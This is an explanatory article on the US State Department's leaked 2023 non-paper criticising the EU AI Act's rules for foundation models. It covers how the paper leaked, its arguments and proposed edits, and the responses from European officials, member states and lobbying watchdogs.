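# The US government's 2023 non-paper on the EU AI Act

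## How the paper was sent and how it became public

In 2023 the United States government sent European officials a confidential critique of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, while EU institutions were still negotiating the text. The critique came from the State Department, with line-by-line edits to some provisions. Bloomberg revealed it on 6 October 2023 in a story that the Borneo Bulletin reprinted as *EU's AI policy will only benefit 'Big Tech', US warns*. Politico also reported on a US "non-paper" about the AI Act, which it dated to August 2023 and which was probably the same document. The full text does not seem to have been published since, so outsiders know the paper only through what journalists quoted from it.

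### The law and the people negotiating it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would regulate AI according to the risk of how it was used. A few uses, such as "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities, would be illegal. Uses in sensitive areas, including hiring, education, policing, migration and credit scoring, would count as high-risk. Whoever put a high-risk system on the market (the "provider") would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make sure that a human could oversee it. The organisation using the system (the "deployer") would have lighter duties. For some other systems, the only requirement would be to tell people that they were dealing with a machine, and most software would face almost no requirements.

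The US government had an interest in the AI Act because the law binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach users in the EU, and American firms are the leading suppliers of both (Nagrath 2026, *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*). Nagrath writes as a critic of the law, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, but the law's reach is not in dispute.

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of both the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the directly elected European Parliament. Each adopts its own version of the Commission's proposal. Negotiators from both then work out a common text in private meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends. The Council adopted its version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. *Three's Company* (2023), a guide to the vote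 by the law firm Arnold & Porter, counts 771 separate amendments in Parliament's version. The first trilogue took place on the day of Parliament's vote, and the second on 18 July.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 25 September in which the Council's presidency prepared member states for the third trilogue, describes how the negotiators worked. Officials used a table with four columns, three for the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's wording of each provision and a fourth for the draft agreement. Green rows were provisionally settled, yellow rows needed a last check by Parliament, and red rows awaited a political decision. Officials had held ten technical meetings since July to turn rows green. At this stage, a finished sentence that a sympathetic negotiator could put into the fourth column was more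 useful to an outsider who wanted to change the law than a general complaint, which is presumably why the State Department drafted edits.

Governments often deliver such suggestions as a "non-paper", an unofficial document that sets out views without formally committing its sender to them. An earlier American example, the U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), praised the EU's "thoughtful architecture" and noted that its comments were not comprehensive and were "without prejudice" to anything else the US might raise later. It then made several pages of quite specific requests. France, Germany and Italy also used a non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), to put their joint view to the other member states in November 2023. Google (2023), which as a company has no formal diplomatic position, had circulated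 a non-paper that October.

By the summer of 2023 the hardest arguments were about a kind of AI that the Commission had not planned for. Sorting systems by their use works well enough for a program that ranks job applicants, but it is much less clear how to treat a model that can rank applicants, write poems and summarise court files, depending on who builds what on it. The Council had added provisions on "general purpose AI" but left the details for the Commission to work out later. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT about a week before the Council adopted that text.

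Parliament had not yet finished, and its members had half a year to react. In March 2023 the two members steering the law through Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Some members, conservatives among them, resisted, and Parliament settled on a narrower, separate set of duties for providers of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them in an EU database, whatever anyone later used the models for. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. Arnold & Porter expected these provisions to become the basis for the trilogue because they were more developed than anything the Council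 or the Commission had. If that was right, a government unhappy with the rules for foundation models had to direct its objections at Parliament's text.

### From the first feedback to the leak

The 2023 paper was at least the third American attempt to influence the AI Act's wording. According to Bloomberg, US officials pushed back when the Commission published its proposal in 2021. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) reports that they sent written feedback to EU lawmakers in March 2022 and followed it with a non-paper in October. Euractiv obtained a copy of the non-paper and found that it repeated much of the March feedback, down to the wording.

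The October 2022 paper dealt with the Council's draft, which the Czech government was steering as holder of the rotating presidency. Among other things, the United States wanted a narrower definition of AI and less responsibility for the makers of general-purpose systems. Euractiv reported that the paper went only to the Commission and selected officials in some EU capitals, just before the member states were due to agree their common position. The US Mission to the EU declined to comment. The 2023 episode closely followed this pattern of an unofficial paper sent to a few chosen readers shortly before a decision, a leak to a news outlet, and no comment from the sender.

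Politicians discussed the subject in person on 31 May 2023 in Luleå, Sweden, at the fourth ministerial meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which the US and the EU try to coordinate their policies. Secretary of State Antony Blinken co-chaired the meeting, and Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, attended. Agence Europe's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council, Thierry Breton stresses importance of global rules* (2023) reports that Breton used his meeting with Blinken to stress the need for "global rules" on AI. Parliament's committees had agreed their text on 11 May and the full vote was two weeks away, so everyone in Luleå could know what the new duties for foundation models would look like.

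The meeting was harmonious in public. The joint statement, published by the White House (2023), committed both sides to "a risk-based approach to AI" and added generative AI to their existing work on shared terms and ways of measuring risk. Officials also announced a voluntary code of conduct, which Blinken said would be open to all like-minded countries. NDTV reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took part in the talks. But Bloomberg later reported that Blinken had objected to a number of Parliament's proposals for controlling generative AI in a meeting with Commission officials during the same visit. It did not specify which proposals. The two accounts are compatible, because both sides could endorse a "risk-based" approach while disagreeing about whether Parliament's new rules still followed one.

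Blinken's own government was also divided. On the day of the meeting, Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Risks Divide Biden Administration Over EU's AI Rules* (2023) reported that some White House and Commerce Department officials supported the EU's strong measures for products such as ChatGPT, while national security officials and some people in the State Department thought aggressive regulation would put the US at a competitive disadvantage. Bloomberg wrote that the split had left the US without a coherent response in Luleå. The later paper came from the State Department, where some of the sceptics worked, so it may not have reflected the whole administration's view. Bloomberg called it Washington's most detailed position on the law, and perhaps the administration had settled its differences over the summer. But the October story still described mixed messages from Washington, and it did not show whether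 the White House or the Commerce Department had approved the edits.

Parliament voted on its negotiating position on 14 June. If Politico's date is right, the State Department sent the non-paper in August, between the second trilogue in July and the third in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October. In late September, a note from the Council presidency still listed foundation models among the questions awaiting a political solution. Bloomberg's story appeared three days after the Strasbourg meeting ended, when the rules on foundation models, which most concerned the Americans, were still unsettled.

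### What Bloomberg had, and whether Politico had the same thing

The story ran under the names of Peter Martin, Jillian Deutsch and Anna Edgerton. The byline and date come from a page by BSA (2023), a software trade group whose policy chief the reporters had interviewed. They wrote that Bloomberg News had obtained "previously undisclosed documents", but did not say from whom. Their account of how the State Department had used the documents came from people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the documents were private. These people said the department had shared its feedback, including line edits, with "European counterparts" in the weeks before the story. One of them added that the US had offered the comments in a spirit of cooperation and that some member states had raised similar concerns about Parliament's version. This favorable description of the critique may be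 a weak hint about where the source worked.

The State Department and the Commission both declined to comment, and the story doesn't record either of them confirming or disputing the documents. Since the reporters had the text and quoted from it, there is little reason to doubt that the paper was real. There is less evidence about who received it and when. "European counterparts" could mean the Commission, the foreign ministries of a few member states or a much longer list, and the only evidence for the timing is the anonymously sourced phrase "in recent weeks".

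Other outlets soon repeated Bloomberg's story, but they had no separate access to the paper, so their reports don't independently confirm it. TNW's *EU's AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023), published the same day, credited Bloomberg and changed "European counterparts" to "EU heads". Two weeks later, *Foreshadowing Biden's AI Executive Order?* (2023), from the law firm Mintz, described the paper as a State Department "letter", a word that Bloomberg had not used.

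Politico's report could be a second, independent source. The original is hard to trace, and its content is known through *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying. Citing Politico, *Byte by byte* says that the US government sent European policymakers a non-paper with specific "suggested edits" in August 2023. It quotes one that would have loosened a requirement that the outside experts checking foundation models be independent. It mentions the 2022 American non-paper on the Council's position separately, so a mix-up between the two can be ruled out.

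There are good reasons to think that Bloomberg and Politico were describing the same document. In both accounts the US government sent European officials edits, which is much less common than sending opinions. Bloomberg said that the analysis dealt mostly with Parliament's version, and the edit Politico quoted concerns duties for foundation models, which Parliament had introduced. The dates are also roughly compatible. A paper sent at the end of August would have been five weeks old when Bloomberg's story appeared, which fits "recent weeks", while one sent in the first days of August would have been nine weeks old, a less natural fit.

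Still, nobody has confirmed that Bloomberg and Corporate Europe Observatory were describing the same document. Bloomberg never used the word "non-paper", and Corporate Europe Observatory did not connect the August document with Bloomberg's story. The two accounts quote different passages, so comparing the wording doesn't settle the question. Bloomberg also described its material as "previously undisclosed", and Corporate Europe Observatory gave no date for Politico's report. If Politico published first, Bloomberg's reporters either overlooked its report or had something else. Bloomberg wrote of "documents", in the plural, so there may have been an analysis and a separate set of edits, and Politico may have seen only the edits. The State Department may also have written twice, in August and again in September.

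The simplest explanation is that the US sent the paper once, in late August, perhaps in more than one part, and that it reached two newsrooms. This seems clearly more likely than the US sending two sets of edits to the same chapter of the Act within a few weeks, but it is still an inference. A copy could settle the matter, and a member state may well have one on file. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained Google's and Microsoft's position papers from the same months through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. A foreign government's paper would probably be harder to get, because freedom of information laws tend to protect diplomatic correspondence more strictly than letters from companies.

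## What the US government argued

In 2023 the State Department seems to have directed most of its criticism at Article 28b of Parliament's text, which set out the duties of companies that develop foundation models. The article isn't named in the press accounts, but it dealt with two subjects that appear in them. Bloomberg described a complaint about rules on how companies develop AI models, and the one edit Politico quoted concerns the experts who check foundation models.

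### Article 28b

Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, lists what the provider of a foundation model would have had to do. Before and during development, it had to show that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to examine whether its data sources were suitable and might contain biases. The model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and meet sustainability standards. The provider also had to write extensive documentation for the companies that would build on the model, and enter the model in an EU database before releasing it.

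The article mentioned independent experts twice, in the work on risks and in the evaluation of the model's performance and safety. Parliament used the words "such as" to present their involvement as an example of an appropriate method, so a provider could arguably have chosen another.

According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the official summary of the vote, providers of generative models had further duties. They had to disclose that content was AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

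These duties applied only to providers, who had to comply even if all their customers used the model for low-risk tasks. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), another law firm's briefing, notes that companies using a foundation model had no duties under Article 28b, though they could have duties elsewhere in the Act if their system was high-risk.

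### The argument as Bloomberg reported it

Bloomberg's story, as the Borneo Bulletin reprinted it, contains three direct quotations from the 2023 US paper, fewer than forty words in total. The rest is the reporters' paraphrase, including the claim about smaller firms that most other outlets repeated. The headline, which has the US warning that the law will "only" benefit Big Tech, is stronger than anything in the story below it. With the paper's own words in quotation marks, the case looks roughly like this:

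1. Parliament's rules focus on how companies develop AI models, but rules should focus on the risks of how people actually use them. (Bloomberg's paraphrase.)
2. Some of the rules rest on terms that are "vague or undefined". (The paper's words.)
3. Compliance costs money, so the law would favour companies that can afford it and hurt smaller ones. (Bloomberg's paraphrase.)
4. Training large language models already takes a lot of resources. (Bloomberg's paraphrase.)
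5. The rules would therefore probably hamper "investment in AI R&D and commercialisation in the EU" and have the effect of "limiting the competitiveness of European firms". (The paper's words, apart from "probably hamper".)
6. So the EU could lose part of "the expected boost to productivity", and jobs and investment could "potentially" move elsewhere. (The paper's words in quotation marks, the rest condensed.)

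Bloomberg used the word "because" to link the cost of training to the loss of investment. The other links in the argument are a reconstruction, and the State Department may have presented its points in a different order.

The argument is based on a preference for regulating how AI is used. NAIAC (2023), a paper from the committee that advises the US president on AI, borrows an example from IBM. A system that recommends TV shows poses little risk, while one that screens job applications can greatly affect a person's economic opportunities. Both could run on the same foundation model. Rules for the hiring tool would address the risk where it arises without affecting the TV recommendations, whereas rules for the model would require its developer to take precautions for uses that may never happen.

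This is a good argument for risks that arise from how a model is used, but some risks don't. If a model has learned a prejudice from its training data, every product built on it may inherit that prejudice, and a company that uses the model to make a hiring tool usually can't inspect the data. One check by the developer may then be cheaper and more effective than separate checks by each of its customers. So a lot depends on who can best find and fix each fault, and that will vary.

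Bloomberg gave no examples of the "vague or undefined" terms, but the Act's wording on foreseeable risks to democracy and "appropriate levels" of predictability may be among them. A developer could not easily tell whether it had done enough to meet either requirement. Defenders of the Act could reply that EU laws of this kind leave such details to technical standards. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* predicted that meeting the standards would be the surest way to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. But Europe's standards bodies still had to write them, so an investor deciding in 2023 whether to fund a European model would have had to guess what they would require.

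The law's vagueness also makes the claim about smaller firms more plausible. Suppose that testing, documentation and legal advice for one model cost €2 million. That is 0.002% of revenue for a company with revenue of €100 billion, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of €10 million. When the law is less clear, more of the money goes to lawyers, and a small firm can't spread their fees over many products.

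Parliament had tried to protect small firms. Its text exempted research and open-source AI components, and it promoted "sandboxes" in which companies could test AI under the supervision of public authorities. But the open-source exemption did not cover foundation models, so it offered little to a European start-up that wanted to train one and release it as open source. Most small AI firms, however, build on other companies' foundation models instead of training their own, and the documentation that Article 28b required from providers would have helped them. The American argument about smaller firms is strongest for the few European companies trying to compete directly with OpenAI or Google.

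The US used the expense of training to explain the loss of investment, but that expense could make regulation matter either less or more. If a company has to raise hundreds of millions of euros for a model, a few million for compliance shouldn't decide whether it invests. But if European investors already hesitate to fund such a model, legal uncertainty could be what stops them. Bloomberg reported no figures from the paper that would help show which is more likely.

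The AI Act covers any provider whose models reach users in the EU, so a start-up that moves from Paris to San Francisco still has to comply if it wants European customers. Moving helps only if it gives up those customers or serves them later. The law could well delay products in Europe, which would fit the warning about productivity. But the warning that jobs and investment would migrate also assumes that founders and investors prefer to be close to the market where they can launch first. The quotations don't state this assumption, but it is plausible, and the paper qualified the warning with "potentially".

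The US government complained that the Act favours big technology companies, even though most of them are American. One possible explanation is that the paper was for European readers, who would care more about European start-ups than about Microsoft. Nathaniel Fick, who led the State Department's work on digital policy, gave another at a public Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 15 November 2023 (transcript published as *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition*, 2024). He said the Act "would deter entrepreneurs from building AI businesses in Europe", and that the US wanted large technology companies to grow in allied countries too, because this would help in the competition with common adversaries. He thought continental Europe had already regulated itself out of cloud computing. He had made the same case to President Macron in France a week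 earlier.

Fick's testimony is the closest thing to an on-the-record version of the 2023 paper. He told the senators that events had overtaken the Act because the Commission drafted it before ChatGPT. But Parliament had updated the text for this reason, and the State Department disliked that update most. Perhaps he meant that any detailed law on AI will soon be out of date, which is a more serious objection and also applies to Article 28b.

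### "Sufficiently" independent

Only one of the line edits is known in any detail. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites Politico, the US recommended that the experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent, not fully.

The change would have mattered most for experts with some tie to the company. A university researcher whose laboratory receives a grant from Google could hardly count as fully independent of Google, but might be sufficiently independent to evaluate its model. The same is true of a consultant whom the developer pays for the evaluation. The quoted edit doesn't make clear whether a separate team inside the company could qualify. The provider would have decided what was sufficient, and a regulator could have challenged that decision only afterwards.

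A practical argument for the edit is that a strict independence rule might have left very few people to do the checking. In 2023 few people knew how to evaluate a large model, and many of them had worked for the companies or taken their money. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that many European AI experts receive funding from big technology firms, and it worries about their independence for that reason. Companies also pay the auditors of their accounts, and the law still treats those auditors as independent if they follow certain rules.

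The edit lacked those rules, at least in the part that became public. It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about "vague or undefined" terms, because "sufficiently" is itself very vague. Defining independence, for example with a limit on funding, would have answered both concerns. Still, unlike Microsoft, the US didn't ask Parliament to drop the experts. Article 28b mentioned them only as an example of a suitable method, so the edit would have loosened a provision that was already fairly loose.

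### The reasoning in the 2022 paper

The earlier American non-paper, whose full text is public, gives some of the reasoning. The U.S. government wrote it in October 2022, before ChatGPT or Article 28b existed.

Several of the US government's requests concerned the scope of the law. US officials thought that the definition of AI still covered "hand-crafted rules-based systems", in which a programmer writes every rule and none are learned from data. They recommended a definition closer to the one in American rules for federal agencies, which covers systems that learn from data or handle unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight.

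The US government also disliked how the draft identified high-risk systems. Any system used for a purpose on the Act's list was high-risk unless an exception applied. The US wanted each system assessed individually, based on the sources of threat, the system's vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and severity of harm. It also wanted companies to be able to appeal if they thought regulators had wrongly put them in the high-risk category. Under this approach, a program that sorts job applications by date would escape the stricter duties more easily than one that rejects applicants. But someone would have to carry out all those assessments, and a company can check a list much faster than it can predict the result of an assessment.

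The US asked the Council to separate the responsibilities of a general-purpose model's original maker from those of the companies that turn it into a high-risk system. The draft would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to any provider whose general-purpose system might be put to a high-risk use. US officials called this "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because the provider often can't tell who uses its system or for what. Euractiv noted at the time that the leading providers were large American companies such as Microsoft and IBM.

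This is probably the best argument in either paper, but Parliament's text had partly answered it by the summer of 2023. Most of the duties that Article 28b gave providers concerned things they controlled, such as data, testing and documentation. A later note by the Council of the EU describes both Article 28b and the Council's own article on general-purpose AI as attempts to distribute responsibilities more fairly among the companies involved. Providers' limited view of later uses was still a problem for the duty to reduce "foreseeable" risks, but it was no reason to object to a check of the training data. To oppose that check too, the US needed the broader claim that regulators shouldn't start from development at all, which is the claim Bloomberg reported in 2023.

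In much of the 2022 paper, the US openly defended American commercial interests. It wanted to remove any provisions that would force providers to share trade secrets with the companies building on their systems. It was also worried that the Council's draft gave authorities access to the source code (the human-readable text of a program) of high-risk systems when "necessary". The US asked who would decide what was necessary, whether the owner could object, and what would happen to the material afterwards. It wanted European bodies to be able to use American technical standards, and it suggested deleting or defining the phrase "digital sovereignty", which it feared would be used to exclude foreign products. It also asked for "like-minded international partners" to have a say in the board that would help oversee the Act.

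The remaining requests concerned governments. The draft exempted foreign authorities only when they cooperated with Europe on law enforcement under a formal agreement. US officials proposed a wider exemption. They said that border control fell outside the draft's version, that much police cooperation happens without formal agreements, and that many American agencies would probably stop sharing information rather than risk exposing their methods. They also corrected the grammar of a provision on biometric identification that seemed to refer to the "critical infrastructure" of natural persons.

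Some of the US's 2022 arguments clearly returned in 2023. In 2022 it had already complained about undefined terms, asking for definitions of "output" and "used in the Union", and had argued that duties should follow the risk of a particular use. It had also raised concern for small businesses, but only in a remark about conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements, and its effect on transatlantic trade. The forecast of lost productivity, jobs leaving Europe and weaker European firms seems new, as does the point about the cost of training language models. The edit on independent experts was also new, since it concerned an article that Parliament hadn't written in 2022.

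Bloomberg didn't mention trade secrets or police cooperation, but the US seems to have remained interested in both, since Fick raised them at the Senate hearing a few weeks after the story. Both issues may well have been in the 2023 paper, and the reporters may have found the warnings about jobs more newsworthy.

### What the US was doing at home

The preference for regulating use matched American practice. Brookings describes a system in which each federal agency applies its existing powers to AI in its own field. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against discrimination by hiring software, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires lenders to explain credit refusals by AI systems. But the US government had not fully carried out the approach its diplomats were recommending. A 2019 executive order had told agencies to plan how they would regulate AI,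 and by December 2022 only five of the 41 major agencies had produced a plan.

The more general American rules were voluntary. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The US had already asked the EU in 2022 to accept, as part of cooperation between governments, risk assessments similar to NIST's standards as a way to comply with the Act. In July 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers and Industry Continue the Push for AI Regulation* (2023), seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally, "in part by independent experts". The State Department sent its edit on expert independence to the Europeans soon afterwards. Both texts gave outsiders a role in testing and left the companies considerable freedom,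 but only the State Department's edit would have been part of a law.

Fick defended the voluntary approach, telling the senators, "Voluntary equals innovation. Voluntary also equals speed." He also called the commitments a first step, and in written answers after the hearing the State Department accepted that domestic regulation might include "enforceable actions". Some other officials had gone further by siding with the EU in May, and Bloomberg reported in October that others had begun to look more favourably on mandatory rules.

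President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Mintz had reported earlier that month that the order would rely on voluntary testing guidelines, but it required developers of the most powerful systems to give the Commerce Department information about them, including safety test results. Raul and Mushka pointed out in *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy* that this duty already applied before the EU had adopted its own law. The order identified the models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, so the duty depended on how a company had built its model rather than how anyone used it.

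Less than four weeks after Bloomberg's story, it had become hard for the US to object on principle to rules that start with a model's development. The State Department could still have defended the difference between the order and Article 28b. The order called for information from a handful of developers and left them free to release their models, while Article 28b covered foundation models of any size and made compliance a condition of entering the European market. The disagreement was now more about how many developers such rules should cover and how much they should require.

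## How European officials and lobbying watchdogs responded

European officials said almost nothing in public about the 2023 US paper. The Commission declined to comment on Bloomberg's story. The only hint of the member states' reaction comes from one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, who said some governments shared the American concerns about Parliament's text. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were defending that text in the trilogue, don't seem to have commented on the paper.

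Tudorache may well have heard the criticism in person. He was in Washington in the second half of September 2023, a few weeks after the State Department probably sent the paper, and told Axios (2023) that he was meeting people in Congress, the White House and the State Department. He called the White House's voluntary commitments a good start but thought they would not be enough. He said the EU had relied on a voluntary code against online misinformation and learned after six or seven years that it needed hard rules. He had also "heard all possible arguments" against regulating foundation models, he said, and they had not stopped Parliament. He was answering a question about lobbying by technology companies, not replying to the American paper, which he didn't mention.

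The same is true of Tudorache's interview with Euronews about two weeks after Bloomberg's story. In *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, Fleming-Jones (2023) asked him whether the duties for foundation models could disappear from the law. "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears," Tudorache answered. He didn't want to reduce the duties, but he was willing to narrow the definition of a foundation model, because people had begun to use the term for much smaller models too. Negotiators were looking for technical criteria to identify the most powerful ones. A narrower definition would have helped some of the small European developers the Americans said they were worried about. However, the Council had also complained that Parliament's rules were too broad, and Tudorache had to reach a deal with it.

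The silence has fairly ordinary explanations. Answering the paper would have confirmed a leaked diplomatic document, and the US had no vote on the law. Members of the European Parliament reacted much more loudly in November, when three governments that did have votes took a similar position.

### France, Germany and Italy

Italy, France and Germany circulated their joint non-paper on the weekend of 18 November 2023, six weeks after Bloomberg's story. They insisted that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", which was also the main American objection. Like the Americans, they wanted clearer definitions. They also warned that "unnecessary administrative burdens" would hinder innovation in Europe.

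For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a "model card", in which the developer explains how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. They suggested that a card might include the model's size, its intended use, studies of its biases and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A public body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. After an observation period and an impact assessment, the EU could add them if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and didn't correct the problem.

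This went further than anything known from the State Department's paper, which had suggested edits to Parliament's text. The three governments wanted to replace the text's duties for foundation models with something much lighter.

An official in Parliament told Euractiv that the proposal from France, Germany and Italy was "a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative member, also rejected it. Voss argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. He was not keen on strict rules and in March had opposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, so his reaction suggests that the three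 governments had lost the support of even Parliament's moderates.

Paris, Berlin and Rome had their own reasons for taking a position similar to Washington's, and some of these were older than the American paper. In May 2022, when France chaired the Council, it proposed rules for foundation models regardless of their use, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. A year later France had a company to protect, Mistral AI, which launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. One of its owners and advisers was Cédric O, a former minister for the digital economy under President Macron. In June, O helped to organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives attacked Parliament's text, complaining of "disproportionate compliance costs" and predicting a "critical productivity gap between the two sides of the Atlantic".

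The American warnings about productivity and competitiveness came about two months after this letter, so if there was any borrowing, the State Department more likely took the argument from European executives.

Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, made the same argument about smaller firms as the US. In October 2023, he shared a stage with the founder of Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models backed by SAP and Bosch. Habeck warned that very large companies could comply with the Act while smaller ones might struggle, and gave Aleph Alpha as his example. He had an obvious domestic reason to make this argument. He later said at the company's press conference, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much."

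Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral, told TIME that regulating applications instead of models was "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture", by which he presumably meant rules that would entrench the big American companies. So the US government and Mistral both wanted the EU not to regulate models, and Mistral hoped this would help it against American competitors. Mistral had ties to American industry itself, since its founders had worked for Google and Meta, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, was a major investor. But Macron and Habeck would have wanted national champions even without prompting from Schmidt or the State Department.

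### The watchdog's case

Corporate Europe Observatory made the strongest public criticism of the American papers, starting with the 2022 paper. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, which it published in February 2023, described that paper as part of a "last-ditch push by the US Government" and called it "an unusually overt display of interference in European law-making". In a chapter titled "Back-up from Uncle Sam", the Observatory compared the American requests with what technology companies wanted and found that they matched on the definition of AI, the criteria for high-risk systems and the duties of general-purpose providers.

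Some of the US government's wording is close to Google's, but the shared words are common and the argument behind them is obvious. In July 2022 Google told the Commission that some requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Three months later the US government used the phrase "in some cases impossible".

The Observatory also obtained a record of a July 2021 conversation between Microsoft's lobbyists and Roberto Viola, of the Commission department in charge of drafting the Act. They discussed "the EU and US position on the draft AI regulation", including the draft's possible effect on start-ups and small businesses. Microsoft was talking to the Commission about small firms two years before the State Department used them as an argument in the 2023 paper. The record doesn't show whether Microsoft or the US government got the point from the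 other.

Not all small firms saw it this way. In a September 2022 letter, the trade group BSA, which Corporate Europe Observatory describes as a creation of Microsoft, urged the EU to reject rules on general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who ran the European Digital SME Alliance, said big technology companies had asked some firms in his network to sign the letter. The alliance advised them not to because it saw no benefit for small businesses. According to the Observatory, exempting the maker of a model would shift the duties to the smaller companies that build products with it. Toffaletti was talking about an earlier draft of the law, so his remarks don't directly answer the 2023 paper, but they do show that the US could not speak for all small European businesses.

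Corporate Europe Observatory discussed the US non-paper in *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 investigation that is mostly about lobbyists' access to policymakers. On 12 October 2023, the group took records of lobby meetings from Parltrack, a database that tracks the European Parliament's activities, and searched the meeting descriptions for AI and similar terms in several languages. It then used public information to sort the lobbyists by type.

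Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023. Two-thirds of them (185) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% from 2019 to 2022, and about one in ten was with civil society. The imbalance was larger at the Commission, where senior officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI in 2023 with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff.

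These figures are good evidence that industry had more access than its critics, but they have limits. Most members of Parliament could choose whether to report their meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, didn't have to report any. Industry also includes European companies as well as American ones. In the Observatory's earlier count, Siemens and Bosch were both among the ten lobbyists with the most meetings in Parliament, and BEUC, a consumer organisation, was second behind Google. The figures also leave out meetings with national governments, where the three-country non-paper suggests some of the most important lobbying took place.

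We also can't learn much about the US government from these figures. The Observatory had a category for public bodies but didn't publish a separate number for American officials, and a document that diplomats send to their European counterparts wouldn't appear in a register of lobby meetings anyway. Most of the meetings in Parliament were too early to have anything to do with the 2023 paper, because members held 225 of the 277 before the vote in June.

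### Did the US ask for what the companies wanted?

The Observatory relies on the edit about independent experts to connect the 2023 paper with the big technology companies. It describes the removal of outside verification as an important demand of theirs and presents the American edit as support for it. The position papers it obtained make it possible to compare what each side wanted.

| | Outside checks on foundation models | What the law should focus on |
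|---|---|---|
| US government, August 2023 | Experts need only be "sufficiently" independent | How people use AI |
| Microsoft, September 2023 | Delete the references to independent experts | "More targeted" rules for foundation models, with feasible duties |
| Google, October 2023 | No general duty to use outside testers | High-risk uses, with a code of practice for the most advanced models |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Developers publish test results in a model card, which a public body could check | Applications, with codes of conduct for models |

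All four wanted weaker outside checks than Parliament did, but their requests differed. A company could have accepted the American wording quite easily, so the Observatory is right that it would have helped Microsoft, although Microsoft wanted a larger concession.

Google gave two reasons in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*: there were too few qualified testers, and a tester who worked for several competitors might learn all their secrets. The shortage would also support the American edit, but the worry about secrets is a reason to keep testing in-house, which the US, as far as anyone knows, didn't propose.

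The Observatory seems to have made Google's position sound more extreme than it was. It writes that Google wanted negotiators to reject a tier of rules for advanced foundation models, but in the *Considerations* Google asks them to reject a different tier, for "general purpose systems at scale". Google accepts that the most capable models might need their own tier, provided that models are assigned to it based on performance tests and the details are left to voluntary codes. Perhaps the Observatory was quoting another version of the paper.

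Google and the US government disagreed on two other points. Google argued that the computing power used in training was a poor guide to a model's risk, and it wanted developers to disclose their testing methods but not the results. President Biden's executive order, issued about two weeks later, relied on computing power and required developers to hand over the results. Even if Washington was simply passing on the companies' wishes in the non-paper, it did not follow Google's on these points when it wrote its own rules.

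A better test would be whether the non-paper repeats demands that only the companies had a strong reason to make. Microsoft and Google both wanted to drop the duty to publish summaries of copyrighted training data, while copyright holders were suing them. Both also objected to reporting the environmental impact of their models. Neither Bloomberg's story nor the Observatory's account of Politico's report shows what the US wanted on these points. If the full paper asks for the same deletions, the case that the State Department worked from the companies' lists becomes much stronger.

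The Observatory makes two different claims. In *Byte by byte* it writes that the companies "got support" from the US, which is true if it means that the American edit served their interests. In the summary of its February report it lists the US government's push among the ways technology companies weakened the law, which suggests that the companies were directing it. The Observatory offers only circumstantial evidence for this second claim: technology companies spent $70 million lobbying Congress in 2021, and Schmidt chaired a national commission on AI whose members included people from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. This may help explain why Washington preferred voluntary rules, but Congress didn't write the non-papers, and none of the Observatory's evidence shows that a company drafted or reviewed them.

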